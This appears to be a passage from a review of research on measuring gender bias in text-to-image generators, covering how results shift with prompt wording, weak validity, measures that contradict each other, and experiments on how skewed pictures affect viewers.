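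Results can change with the wording of a prompt even when it names an occupation. Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". A trait prompt contains less information than either of these, so its results may depend even more on the template. Tests are also harder to repeat over time because companies replace their models. Weinmann and colleagues' two rounds of pictures were only four weeks apart.

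There is little evidence that trait scores agree with other measures. For "competent", the encoder test and the picture counts lead to different conclusions, although they used different models. It is unknown whether the scores predict anything that matters, such as the gender balance of pictures in advertisements or school materials.

A more basic problem is that it can be unclear which stereotype a test item is supposed to express. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) found many such items in four sets of test sentences for language models. Some trait prompts have the same weakness. DALL-E 2 produced only men for "a gullible person," but without evidence that people consider men more gullible, it's hard to call this a stereotype. A tester can avoid the problem by writing down, for each adjective, which belief it tests and which survey shows that people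 hold it.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach and colleagues ask researchers to define a concept precisely before choosing how to measure it. Otherwise, two reasonable measures of gender bias can contradict each other. For example, a model that always produced women would get the worst possible score on Friedrich and colleagues' measure and a perfect score on Pikuliak's.

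Jacobs and Wallach also consider what happens once people start using a measure. If buyers compared generators by their results for "a competent person", a developer could get an even split by adding "woman" to half of those prompts. The generator would then score perfectly but might still draw mostly men when a longer prompt described a competent engineer in a workshop.

### How skewed pictures affect viewers

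Measuring how pictures affect people requires an experiment, not just a count of the women and men shown. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had about 450 Americans search Google for occupations, some for pictures and others for written descriptions, and then rate how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. Those who had searched for pictures reported stronger gender associations.

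The experiment compared pictures with text, so it suggests that pictures spread gender associations effectively, but it doesn't show how much a particular skew matters. Vlasceanu and Amodio's hiring experiment comes closer to showing this, because they varied the proportion of men in the pictures. Both experiments used occupations and search results, so their findings may not carry over to traits or to pictures that viewers know are computer-generated.

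For trait prompts, researchers could show one group a set of "competent person" pictures with 23% women, as in Weinmann and colleagues' results, and another group a set with 50%. Both groups would then rate the competence of unfamiliar women and men, or choose between equally qualified candidates. The experiment would also need a version that varied face size and head tilt, to separate the effect of how women are shown from the effect of how many there are.
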